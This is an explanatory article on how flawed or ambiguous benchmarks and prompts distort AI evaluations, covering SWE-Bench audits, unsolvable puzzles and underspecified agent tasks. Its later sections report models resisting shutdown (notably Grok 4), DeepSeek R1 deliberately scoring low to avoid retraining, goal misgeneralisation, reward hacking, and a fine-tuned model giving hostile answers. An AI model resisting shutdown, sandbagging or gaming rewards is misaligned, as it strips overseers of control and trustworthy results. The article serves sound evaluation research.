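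For its February 2026 audit, OpenAI selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced implementation details, as with pyreverse, and in 18.8% they checked behaviour absent from the description, as with SymPy. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

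OpenAI audited only the tasks that o3 didn't solve consistently, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. That is a minimum, because the audit didn't cover the other 362. Those tasks can't be impossible, since o3 solved them, but it may have solved some only by guessing or remembering an undisclosed detail.

OpenAI found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. A tester who sees only the score would think the model had worked out the requirement from the description, when it had relied on prior knowledge of Django.

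OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (OpenAI, July 2026) reports the results. The public part of the benchmark has 731 tasks. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and marked 286 tasks as suspect. Those 286 were reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, which identified 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI's summary figure is about 30%.

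The agents could read the project's files and run its tests. OpenAI gave them this access so that they could tell whether an instruction was truly underspecified or only seemed vague without the surrounding code.

Some broken tasks have tests that check too little, so an incomplete repair can pass. These tasks aren't unfair to a capable model. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Subtracting them leaves roughly 25% of all tasks by the engineers' count, and 23% by the agents' count, that could fail a correct solution or mislead the model. The two reviews agree more closely on this share than on the total share of broken tasks. The best models passed 80.3% of all tasks, so they must have passed some of the faulty ones.

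OpenAI conducted both audits. It sells coding models, and finding a test faulty excuses what those models still get wrong. But the audits also cast doubt on its models' successes, and the second overturned OpenAI's own recommendation. The two reviews of SWE-Bench Pro weren't fully independent, because they covered the same 286 tasks and the engineers could consult the automatic analysis after forming a first opinion. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true share of faulty tasks may be higher.

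There is some outside support. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a blog post published a day after the February audit, describes an audit of 100 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks, done with Claude's help. It found many tests that were too lenient and one that demanded the wrong behaviour. In that task, which involved a program called flipt, the operator "is not one of" mistakenly did the same as "is one of". The number 3 is not in the list 5, 3.14159, 4, so the operator should return "true", but the hidden test required "false". A model that followed the instruction would fail. A commenter who had checked the whole benchmark put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that the rating firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro for a different reason: some models were copying solutions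 from the projects' stored histories.

SWE-Bench Pro adds a list of requirements to each task to try to prevent overly strict tests. The blog post criticises these lists for often going far beyond what the tests check. A longer instruction can make a task fairer but also give away part of the solution, so the benchmark no longer shows whether the model could have designed the repair itself.

### Puzzles with no solution

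The best-known dispute over unsolvable items concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle whose size the researchers could increase step by step. Beyond a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero on every kind, and the researchers took this "collapse" as a sign of fundamental limits.

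In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river. An actor may never be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is also there, and the boat can't cross empty. Shojaee and colleagues gave the boat two seats for two or three actor-agent pairs, and three seats for more.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that three seats are not enough for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a replication, gives the general rule that a two-seat boat can take at most three pairs across, a three-seat boat at most five, and a boat with four or more seats any number. The study's puzzles with two to five pairs therefore have solutions, but the larger ones don't. A perfect reasoner would also have scored zero on the larger puzzles, so those scores don't measure the models' reasoning ability.

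Lawsen goes further and writes that the models scored zero for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but gives no example of a model doing so. The scores can't distinguish a model that recognized a crossing was impossible from one that mistakenly listed moves for it without noticing that they broke the rules.

The impossible puzzles also don't account for all of the failures. *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* reports that in the Apple study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which is a solvable puzzle. That failure counts against the model, although it is now an old model and the result can't be applied to its successors.

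Lawsen's other criticisms concern the grader. In the Tower of Hanoi, a solver moves n disks from one peg to another, which takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list every move. Lawsen argues that the models had learned the method but stopped early to avoid very long answers. However, at about ten tokens a move, a model with room for 64,000 tokens could list the moves for 12 disks, and most models failed before reaching nine. Lawsen concedes that the token limit can't be the cause, and suggests that the models cut their answers short even though they had room to continue. In a small number of trials, Lawsen asked instead for a short program that solves 15 disks, and several models succeeded. This is weak evidence that they could have carried out the moves. The puzzle is a textbook programming exercise, so a model may have memorised the program.

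Lawsen found that the grader for the block-stacking puzzle is less strict than the prompt. The prompt asks for the smallest possible number of moves, but the grader accepts any sequence that works. Finding some solution is easy, but finding the shortest is much harder in general. A model that follows the instruction may therefore waste effort on a requirement that the grader doesn't check.

The replication used only solvable river-crossing puzzles. According to The Decoder, the models reliably solved even large ones but still struggled with some of moderate difficulty. The number of pairs is apparently a poor measure of how hard a crossing is, which weakens the idea that the models collapse at a certain size. The replication also supports the milder claim that these models had real trouble planning.

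Shojaee and colleagues do not seem to have replied publicly. *The Illusion of Thinking* still gives the boat three seats for all the larger puzzles, and the abstract on Apple's page for the NeurIPS 2025 conference version still includes the claim of "complete collapse".

An unsolvable puzzle can still make a fair test. The rules of a river-crossing puzzle determine whether it has a solution, so a tester could mix solvable and unsolvable versions, tell the model that some have no solution, and mark "no solution" as correct for the unsolvable ones.

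### Taking information out of a task

If a tester can't list the possible readings of an instruction, an experiment may show which parts of it matter. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are language models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. It starts from tasks that the agents can complete at least in part, deletes a piece of information and runs the agents again. The tasks come from SWE-Bench Pro and two other benchmarks, one set in a simulated company and one that tests the use of online tools.

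A language model first divides each instruction into pieces and estimates how much the agent needs each piece and how easily the agent could guess it. After one or two pieces are removed, the new task is classified based on the results of several runs.

- It is outcome-critical if every run fails.
- It is divergent if some runs succeed and the end results differ.
- It is benign if every run reaches the same successful result.
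- It is a new task if every run reaches the same unsuccessful result and that result is a correct response to the shortened instruction.

Removing a detail can easily change a task without making it unclear, and the last class covers these cases. If "find all users between 18 and 34" becomes "find all users", the instruction is still clear. An agent that returns every user has followed it correctly, but the old grader will mark the answer wrong. Of 233 altered tasks from the simulated company, 18 were of this kind and 146 were outcome-critical. The final collection has 285 altered tasks from the three benchmarks.

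This works like the memorising baseline of Geiger and colleagues, with capable agents as the reference learner. The agents had already succeeded with the full instruction, so if they all fail without one sentence, that sentence was probably necessary. Success without the sentence is harder to interpret, because an agent may have found the missing information in the files, guessed it or remembered the task from training. Pu and colleagues exclude instructions with several complete readings, so their method doesn't cover the first of the four faults.

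Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-BENCH*, distinguish more finely between kinds of gap. They took 48 computer tasks and wrote six more versions of each, in which one element was made ambiguous or removed: the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do). In one task, they replaced the goal of counting the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary in one version, and removed the goal in another. The grader still checked for the original task.

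They ran five models, each in four harnesses, the programs that pass information to a model and carry out its actions. With three attempts at each version, this made 20,160 runs. The table gives the percentages of runs that completed the original task, that obeyed its constraints, and that did both. The last column is an estimate, explained below.

| What the agent knew | Completed | Obeyed | Both | Both, with questions answered |
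|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 31.6 |
| Missing goal | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 36.6 |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 34.4 |
| Missing context | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 36.8 |
| Missing constraints | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 3.2 |

When the request omitted the goal, agents mostly left the task unfinished. They finished as often as before when it omitted only the constraints, but broke the rules almost every time. None of 2,880 runs completed the task while following rules that nobody had stated. For the purposes of fair evaluation, that result reflects the instruction more than the agents. In one scheduling task, for example, Huang and colleagues removed the ban on certain kinds of access from the request and then failed agents that used that access.

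Some rules don't need to be stated, however. A person who finds a colleague's password in a folder knows not to use it. A tester can fairly expect an agent to follow such a rule, but should first check that people follow it when given the same instruction and tools. The score of zero is still useful to anyone who gives agents work, because it shows what happens when the user forgets to mention a rule. Similar disputes arise over safety tests with unclear instructions about shutting down.

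### When repeated answers agree

An easier way to look for ambiguity is to give a model the same prompt several times. If the answers differ, the prompt may have several readings. When the answers are programs, the tester runs them all on the same inputs and groups those whose outputs match on every input. Several published methods treat more than one group as a sign that the prompt is unclear, and only then ask the user a question.

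Richter and Papadakis checked whether this works. They used versions of 378 MBPP exercises with ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory descriptions, and drew ten programs for each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B. The programs varied more on average than with the original descriptions. But all ten were equivalent on 50.3% to 73.0% of the exercises, depending on the model and the type of fault, so the method would have missed the fault in those exercises.

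Agreement is harmless when the shared reading is the intended one. On between 23% and 55% of the underspecified exercises, the model settled on the same wrong program every time. This also happened on roughly a tenth of the original exercises, some of which were already unclear. Programs counted as the same if they matched on the benchmark's test inputs, so a few may differ on other inputs. The exercises are also very short, and the faults in them are artificial.

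Part of the problem is the number of samples. If a fraction ε of a model's answers follows a rival reading, k independent samples will miss that reading with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. After ten matching programs, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that rival readings make up less than about 26% of the model's answers. Richter and Papadakis calculate that the tester needs 300 samples to lower that limit to 1%. For all 378 exercises with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this would cost about $391, compared with $13 for ten samples.

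Taking more samples from the same model would not settle whether a prompt is ambiguous. Samples measure how strongly the model is biased towards one reading, whereas ambiguity depends on which readings the text allows. A strongly biased model will give the same answer to an ambiguous prompt every time, just as most people might continue 3, 5, 7 with 9. Differing answers don't prove ambiguity either, since a model may also vary its answers to a clear question that is hard for it. Samples from several different models, or from people, would be a better check because they may not share the same bias.

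In a simulation of clarification, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever its programs disagreed, and a second language model that knew the intended program answered. This raised its success rate on the ambiguous exercises from 36.4% to 51.3%, still far below the 75.8% it reached with the original descriptions. On 23% of the exercises, it gave a wrong answer without asking anything. Its questions could only be about differences between its own programs, so if all of them were based on the same misunderstanding of the main request, it might ask how to handle an empty list instead.

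A tester with access to a model's internals can try to use them to detect ambiguity. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of six models to recognise questions that lack necessary information. A classifier trained on one set of faulty maths problems also worked on another. Given one answerable and one unanswerable problem, it ranked them correctly 77% to 97% of the time. The classifiers did not transfer well to conversations in which a user reveals the requirements one by one. In 74% to 98% of these, the classifier indicated one or two turns too early that the model had enough information. A classifier trained on such conversations did better, but no better than one based only on which words the user had used.

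### When the model should have asked

A person with an unclear assignment would often ask about it. If a model guesses instead and guesses wrong, it may seem fair to blame it for not asking. But not every gap justifies a question. Let p be the chance that the model's best guess is right, L the cost of a wrong guess and c the cost of interrupting the user. If the user can give a full answer, it pays to ask when

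(1 − p) × L > c.

A model that is 90% confident should therefore ask only if a mistake would be more than ten times as bad as asking. It should also check the accessible files first, since a question they already answer wastes the user's time.

The tester has to tell the model enough to weigh these downsides. Pu and colleagues gave agents a tool for asking questions and changed only the part of the prompt about the user. A language model played the user and answered only questions about the deleted information. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 over 300 runs. The last column gives the rise in the average share of each task completed, in percentage points, compared with agents that couldn't ask.

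| Description of the user | Questions | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting to answer, so the agent should not guess | 266 | 25.6 |
| Working on other things but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Very busy, so the agent should ask only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The same model asked the first kind of user it was told about more than twice as many questions as the last. We can't judge whether either number is right without knowing how much an interruption would disrupt the user. A prompt that doesn't describe the user also leaves unspecified whether the model should ask or guess, so a tester who calls 186 questions too many or too few is judging the model by a preference that the prompt left out.

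Models also differ in how often they ask questions. On the altered SWE-Bench Pro tasks, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 81% of its runs when given a tool for asking, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of its runs, and its success rate was 79%, no better than without the tool. Sonnet would therefore rank higher at handling missing information if the test did not let models ask questions, but GPT-5.2 ranks higher when it does.

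In many tests, nobody can answer a model's questions about the task. This is true of SWE-bench, although OpenAI notes that the issues behind such tasks were often part of long exchanges between the people involved. A model that stops to ask which function name the tests expect scores zero, the same as a model that can't program. AM-Bench also leaves questions unanswered, and a run that ends with a sensible question usually counts as unfinished.

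Huang and colleagues try to correct for this afterwards. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced that run's result with the agent's average result when it had all the information. This is generous to the agents, since it assumes that one question gets them everything they lack. Agents did worse with a missing goal than with an ambiguous one before the correction but better after it, because a missing goal more often led them to ask a question. Pu and colleagues saw something similar. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption, but when they left the detail out entirely, agents sometimes noticed that something was missing.

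It hardly helps with missing constraints, where the estimate rises only from zero to 3.2%. Agents with full information succeed about three quarters of the time, which suggests that agents missing a constraint asked in only about 4% of runs. An agent has no reason to ask about a rule unless something leads it to suspect one. The harness also affects how often agents ask. In one of the four harnesses, they asked for clarification in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete information, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the others. Testers should therefore try the same model in another harness before attributing a failure to ask to the model.

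Failure is much stronger evidence against a model when the model has asked a good question and received a full answer. Kamiński and colleagues tested this in conversations with a simulated user who answered questions truthfully. They used a classifier to make the model ask whenever it seemed to lack information, and compared this with a version that always correctly identified whether information was missing. The two had similar success rates, but across four models, the classifier did not reliably do better than letting the model answer as usual. The researchers conclude that most of the remaining failures came from how the models used the answers rather than from failing to detect that they needed to ask.

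## Safety tests: an unintended goal or an unclear instruction

Safety researchers test whether models behave in ways that would be dangerous in use, such as pursuing a goal nobody gave them or resisting being switched off. Like tests of logic or programming, these tests can be flawed because the training or the prompt left the intended behaviour unclear. A tester can discard an ambiguous logic puzzle, but the damage an agent does is real even if unclear instructions caused it.

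### The coin at the end of the level

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it earns. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which it must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gave a reward of 10, and nothing else gave a reward. The layout changed from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

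"Get the coin" and "go to the end" earn the same reward in every training level. The programmers attached the reward to the coin, but the agent has no access to that rule. It has only the rewards it earns, which fit both goals.

Langosco and colleagues call this failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a different goal from the one that training rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. They count it as capable if a little extra training or a better prompt would be enough for it to succeed. This is close to the test that inoculation by fine-tuning applies after a failure. The CoinRun agent seems to meet this condition, because agents went for the coin much more often when Langosco and colleagues placed it at random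 in 2% of the training levels.

The score alone can hide the problem, because an agent on its way to the end of a level will often run into the coin by accident. In a later experiment described in *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, which looks like partial success until it is compared with a baseline agent's 55.50%. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

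Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments is better described as a measure of preference. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had favoured shape over colour, so choosing the gem is a mistake only if the designers intended it to seek lines.

Goal misgeneralisation can be worse than incompetence because the agent uses its skills to pursue the wrong goal. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another. An agent that did nothing, or moved at random, would usually have scored 0 or 1. The agent could see the penalties, which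 were evidence against its goal, but did not act on them.

### Evidence that hardly affects the score

Shah and colleagues also describe a case where the training data did contain enough information to tell two goals apart. In a game called Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn no points, but each one destroys the next monster that attacks. The best plan is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone.

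The researchers trained an agent on games of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, and tested it on games of 200 steps. In the longer games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields afterwards, so it collected fewer apples. An agent trained on games of 100 steps, which included times without monsters, played almost exactly like one trained on games of 200 steps.

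The first agent had received points for eating some apples but had never received a point for a shield, so strictly eliminating rules that contradicted its experience would have excluded "shields are worth points". But always preferring shields was only slightly worse than the intended behaviour in short games, so training did little to discourage it. A neural network may keep a slightly worse rule like this even when a single contrary example would be enough to rule it out by strict elimination.

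### How rare the distinguishing levels can be

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state this point as a theorem. They compare a true goal with a proxy goal, a rival that usually calls for the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every way of playing that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some way of playing that is best for the proxy goal scores more than C below the best possible score on the true goal. In CoinRun, a level with the coin at the end is non-distinguishing. A level with the coin elsewhere usually distinguishes the two goals, unless the agent has to pass the coin on the way to the end.

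Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, and that a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing while the rest are non-distinguishing. In use, the share of distinguishing levels rises to β. Training is never perfect, so suppose it finds some way of playing whose average score is within ε of the best. The theorem states that if

α ≤ ε,

then at least one way of playing that is good enough for training pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls more than β × C short of the best true score.

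The proof uses an agent that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In training, it loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss is at most α, which is within the tolerated error. In use, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels. For example, if α and ε are both 1%, C is 0.9 and every level in use is distinguishing, the agent loses at most 1% of the possible score in training and over 90% in use.

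The theorem shows that training can end with the wrong goal, but not that it will, because the theorem doesn't account for the agent's inductive bias. An agent that loses more than C on every distinguishing level loses more than α × C in training, so training is certain to exclude it only once α reaches ε/C (about 1.1% in the example), not as soon as α exceeds ε.

Nobody knows ε for a real network in advance, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many distinguishing levels are needed in three simple maze games. The table gives the approximate share of these levels at which ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed mixture, stopped producing agents with the wrong goal.

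| Game | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | 10% |

In CoinRun, a 2% share of distinguishing examples had been enough, so no single share is safe in every case. A tester who finds a few such examples in a training set therefore can't conclude that the agent had enough evidence in practice.

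The researchers then tried regret-based training, in which a second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent has high regret and trains the agent on them more often. Regret on a level is the best possible score minus the agent's own score. An agent that ignores the cheese and heads for the corner has high regret wherever the cheese is somewhere else, so those levels soon become more common. The adversary is in effect searching for disambiguating examples, and it needs no information about which rival goal the agent has adopted.

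In theory, this solves the problem. If an agent can see the whole level, the best possible agent has zero regret on every level. An agent whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore falls at most ε short of optimal performance on any mixture of levels, however rare those levels were in training.

The experiments came close to this in some cases. When the cheese was away from the corner in only 1% of levels, every regret-based method trained the agent to find it. The best method, which could edit levels and was given the highest possible score for each, worked in all three games with as few as one distinguishing level in 100,000. But a version that had to estimate the highest possible score from the agent's past results did worse than ordinary training in the game of keys and chests. Distinguishing levels in that game have few chests, so the agent rarely scores high on them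 by chance. The estimates were therefore too low, and the adversary missed these levels.

### When nobody can mark the distinguishing case

Regret-based training also assumes that the designers can create distinguishing levels and reward the right behaviour on them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies a case where this assumption fails. The goal is an AI system that answers questions honestly, even when its developers can't check the answers.

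Friedl and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but not about whether the sun was shining. The program could learn to report honestly, or it could learn to give whatever answer the evaluators would accept as true. If the evaluators never make a mistake during training, both rules produce the same answers and receive the same feedback. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method that relies only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee that the program will be honest.

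The two rules differ only when the evaluators would be wrong. Adding such a case to the training data would not help, because the evaluators would then reward the wrong answer. A better search for examples can't solve this problem unless the developers also find a better way to check the answers.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show that a dishonest agent is likely, since a system's inductive bias might favour honesty. It also leaves open methods that look inside the system as well as at its answers.

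### Which instruction comes first

Tests of whether models resist shutdown have a similar problem in their prompts. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, summarises what he considers the most comprehensive study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to request one at a time. Partway through, a message warned the model that its next request would shut it down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

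The model was told to solve the problems and warned that it was about to shut down, but it wasn't told which mattered more. The researchers therefore added instructions about shutdown. A plain instruction to comply reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3. Grok 4 needed much stronger wording.

| Instruction about shutdown | Grok 4's rate of resistance |
|---|---|
| Comply with it | 72% |
| Comply even if it interferes with the current task | 67% |
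| It takes priority over "literally any other instruction" | 2% |

The two clearer instructions had very different effects. The second lowered the odds of resistance only from about 2.6:1 to about 2:1, while the third lowered them to 1:49.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a stricter measure, counting a run as compliant only if the model requested the next problem immediately after the shutdown warning. Each figure comes from 1,000 runs.

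| What the model knew | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown message may come, and it must comply | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before all other instructions, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after it has finished the task | 100% |

Google DeepMind's researchers conclude that the resistance came mainly from unclear instructions. The last row of the table works as a disambiguating example, because a model whose only goal is to finish its task has no reason to resist once the task is done, while a model with the goal of surviving still does. Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time in that row, which is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models.

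The third row is harder to interpret because the researchers changed two things at once. They told the model which instruction took priority and that it should comply by continuing to request problems. Some earlier failures had occurred because the model interpreted compliance as simply stopping. The researchers also revised the wording after reading Gemini's responses, so they might have found a prompt that happened to suit one model. They addressed this by giving the same wording to o3 and o4-mini, and neither resisted in 500 runs.

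Some commenters on the Google DeepMind post argued instead that a capable model can work out that staying switched on is useful for almost any task, without valuing its survival for its own sake. If they are right, a strong instruction overrides this reasoning but doesn't show that it was absent. Developers also can't write an explicit instruction against every harmful step that might help with a task. One of the researchers replied that a goal taken from the prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries between situations, because the user can change the prompt.

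The experiments are consistent with two explanations: the model was unsure what the user wanted, or it was pursuing task completion and the instruction wasn't strong enough to stop it. Both predict that the model will resist shutdown when the wording is vague and comply once the task is complete. Their predictions differ more clearly when an instruction states that shutdown takes priority over the task but sounds less forceful. Grok 4's 67% is close to such a case. The instruction covered the exact conflict the model faced, so ambiguity is a weak excuse for that result. Grok 4 didn't reliably follow an instruction, which is a fault, but this doesn't prove that it had a goal of survival.

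Thorstad gives several reasons for not reading too much into the study. It used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and most of the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came from one of the thirteen models, Grok 4. He also cites Google DeepMind's result that clearer wording removed the behaviour entirely. However, that result doesn't cover Grok 4, which Google DeepMind didn't test.

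### Doing badly on purpose

Ambiguity can also explain why a model deliberately underperforms. Gerson and Aditya, in *how to design environments for understanding model motives*, recreated a test in which a model takes an arithmetic exam meant to check whether it is ready for release. The model reads in a document that models scoring above 50% will not be released, and that developers will remove some of their knowledge instead. DeepSeek's R1 can score almost 100%, but it scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs.

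R1 may have scored low because it thought the user wanted a low score, although the behaviour looks like an attempt to avoid being altered. Its written reasoning often quoted a sentence in the instructions about finding out whether the model could be released, and combined this with the 50% rule to reach that conclusion. After Gerson and Aditya rewrote the materials to make the user's intention clearer, the rate fell from 60.5% to 4.2% for R1 and from 31.6% to zero for o3.

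They conclude that confusion fully explains the low scores, but besides removing the confusion, their changes made the document longer and moved the threat to a less prominent place, with a note suggesting that models wouldn't see it. A model that wanted to avoid the consequences would then have been less likely to notice them or take them seriously. A cleaner test would leave the threat where it was and add one sentence saying that the user wants the model's best score. The conclusion is also less certain for o3, because OpenAI does not publish the model's full reasoning.

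### The same code for a different reason

In the shutdown tests, the ambiguity is in the prompt, but it can also be in the training data. A 2025 experiment shows why this matters. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model also behaved badly on questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans.

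From the training examples, the model could have learned to write insecure code, to harm users without telling them, or to behave maliciously in general. To test whether the code itself caused the wider misbehaviour, the researchers made a control dataset with the same insecure code, but had the user request it for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model trained on this dataset showed almost none of that misbehaviour. The assistant in the control examples is helping the user, so the examples don't train the model to cause harm.

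The original model's training examples didn't limit the bad behaviour to code, so by the standard of fair evaluation, the model didn't fail to learn a clear rule. But this ambiguity doesn't excuse its later answers in the way that an unclear instruction excuses a model's behaviour in a shutdown test, because a person who asks it a perfectly clear question may still get a hostile answer. The test shows that the model tends to behave badly, and the ambiguous training data explain how it came to do so. The same is true of the CoinRun agent, which really does tend to run to the end of the level.

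Inoculation prompting deliberately uses the effect of context. Developers often can't remove every bad example from training, particularly when a model learns to exploit flaws in the program that scores its work (reward hacking). They instead tell the model in the training prompts that the bad behaviour is allowed, and leave this permission out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to cheat only when it has permission. The method is meant to prevent a failure and adds no new examples, whereas inoculation by fine-tuning adds examples to diagnose one.

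Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) demonstrated the idea with a harmless case. They trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still used capitals. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training did less to make it a general habit. Tan and colleagues explain the control experiment with insecure code in the same way.

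Inoculation prompting often greatly reduces reward hacking in use, but usually not to its level before training, and it can increase cheating during training. Other experiments show a similar limit: a model fine-tuned on documents that describe a claim as false often treats the claim as true afterwards. The purpose of such a document would be clear to a human reader, but the model may learn the claim without the label. Stating the purpose of the training data therefore makes the target clear but doesn't ensure that the model learns it.

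### Does ambiguity excuse dangerous behaviour?

Dangerous behaviour is dangerous whatever its cause, including an unclear instruction. But a developer still has to know the cause to choose a remedy, and how often the behaviour would occur to judge the danger. The developer may not be able to learn either from a single failure rate.

A tester can learn about a model's disposition by varying the situation and seeing what changes the behaviour. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) explains why the rate of a behaviour is hard to interpret on its own. If one model interferes with shutdown less often than another, it may care less about its survival, or it may be less inclined to interfere with anything. The two explanations predict different behaviour when a threat to the model doesn't look like a shutdown. It is more informative to compare cases where interfering would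 change the outcome with cases where it wouldn't.

The researchers built 11 simulated settings, such as an office where an AI system sorts messages for the chief executive, and varied 12 factors independently across 23 models. Six factors were "strategic", meaning that they affected what a model pursuing its own goals would gain from misbehaving. Examples are a threat to replace the model and human checks on its actions. The other six included the date, irrelevant text and instructions not to do anything humans would disapprove of. They estimated each factor's effect with the model

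log(odds of misbehaviour) = b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂,

where b depends on the model and the setting, and each c is the contribution of one factor. They used odds because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much larger relative change than a rise from 50% to 54%, although both are four percentage points.

Strategic and non-strategic factors explained the models' behaviour about equally well. UK AISI, the government institute that ran the study, concludes in its summary, *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, that misbehaviour in earlier tests was partly a sign of genuine misalignment. The paper itself avoids calling the behaviour it measured "misaligned", since other explanations often fit. That caution seems right, because one of the two most influential strategic factors was whether the prompt gave the model a goal, and a model that misbehaves to achieve an assigned goal may be taking its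 instructions too far. UK AISI also acknowledges that a different choice of factors could have changed the balance between the two kinds.

The way testers find bad behaviour can distort such comparisons. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a researcher who threatens a model with replacement and adjusts the scenario until the model misbehaves. The researcher then removes the threat, and the misbehaviour becomes less common. The threat may not have caused the misbehaviour, because the scenario was tuned to produce it with the threat present, and almost any change might have reduced it. Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by adjusting their own scenarios on random combinations of factors.

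Ruling out confusion doesn't establish malice either. *Model Incrimination* describes a method in which investigators read a model's reasoning to find possible motives, then test them by changing the environment. They concluded that Kimi K2 Thinking took shortcuts because it tended to prefer less effort, but they couldn't establish with confidence whether it knew the user would object.

Whether the training data caused a failure is a separate question. The CoinRun researchers could change the training levels and see the goal change, and the insecure-code researchers could change the reason given for the code. An outside tester of a commercial model with secret training data can change only the prompt. If a clearer prompt removes the behaviour, the tester learns that the prompt mattered, but not whether training taught the model to put finishing a task before obeying an instruction.

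The risk in use depends on the situations the model will meet. Roughly,

expected harm = Σ (how often a situation occurs × rate of bad behaviour in it × harm done),

where the sum covers all the situations. A test estimates the rate in one of them. If users often give instructions as vague as those in the test, the rate under the vague wording is the relevant one, and it makes no difference to the harm that a clearer instruction would have prevented it. Suppose that half of Grok 4's users gave it the weakest of the three shutdown instructions and half gave it the strongest. It would then resist in 37% of these cases, even though the strongest instruction almost eliminates the problem.

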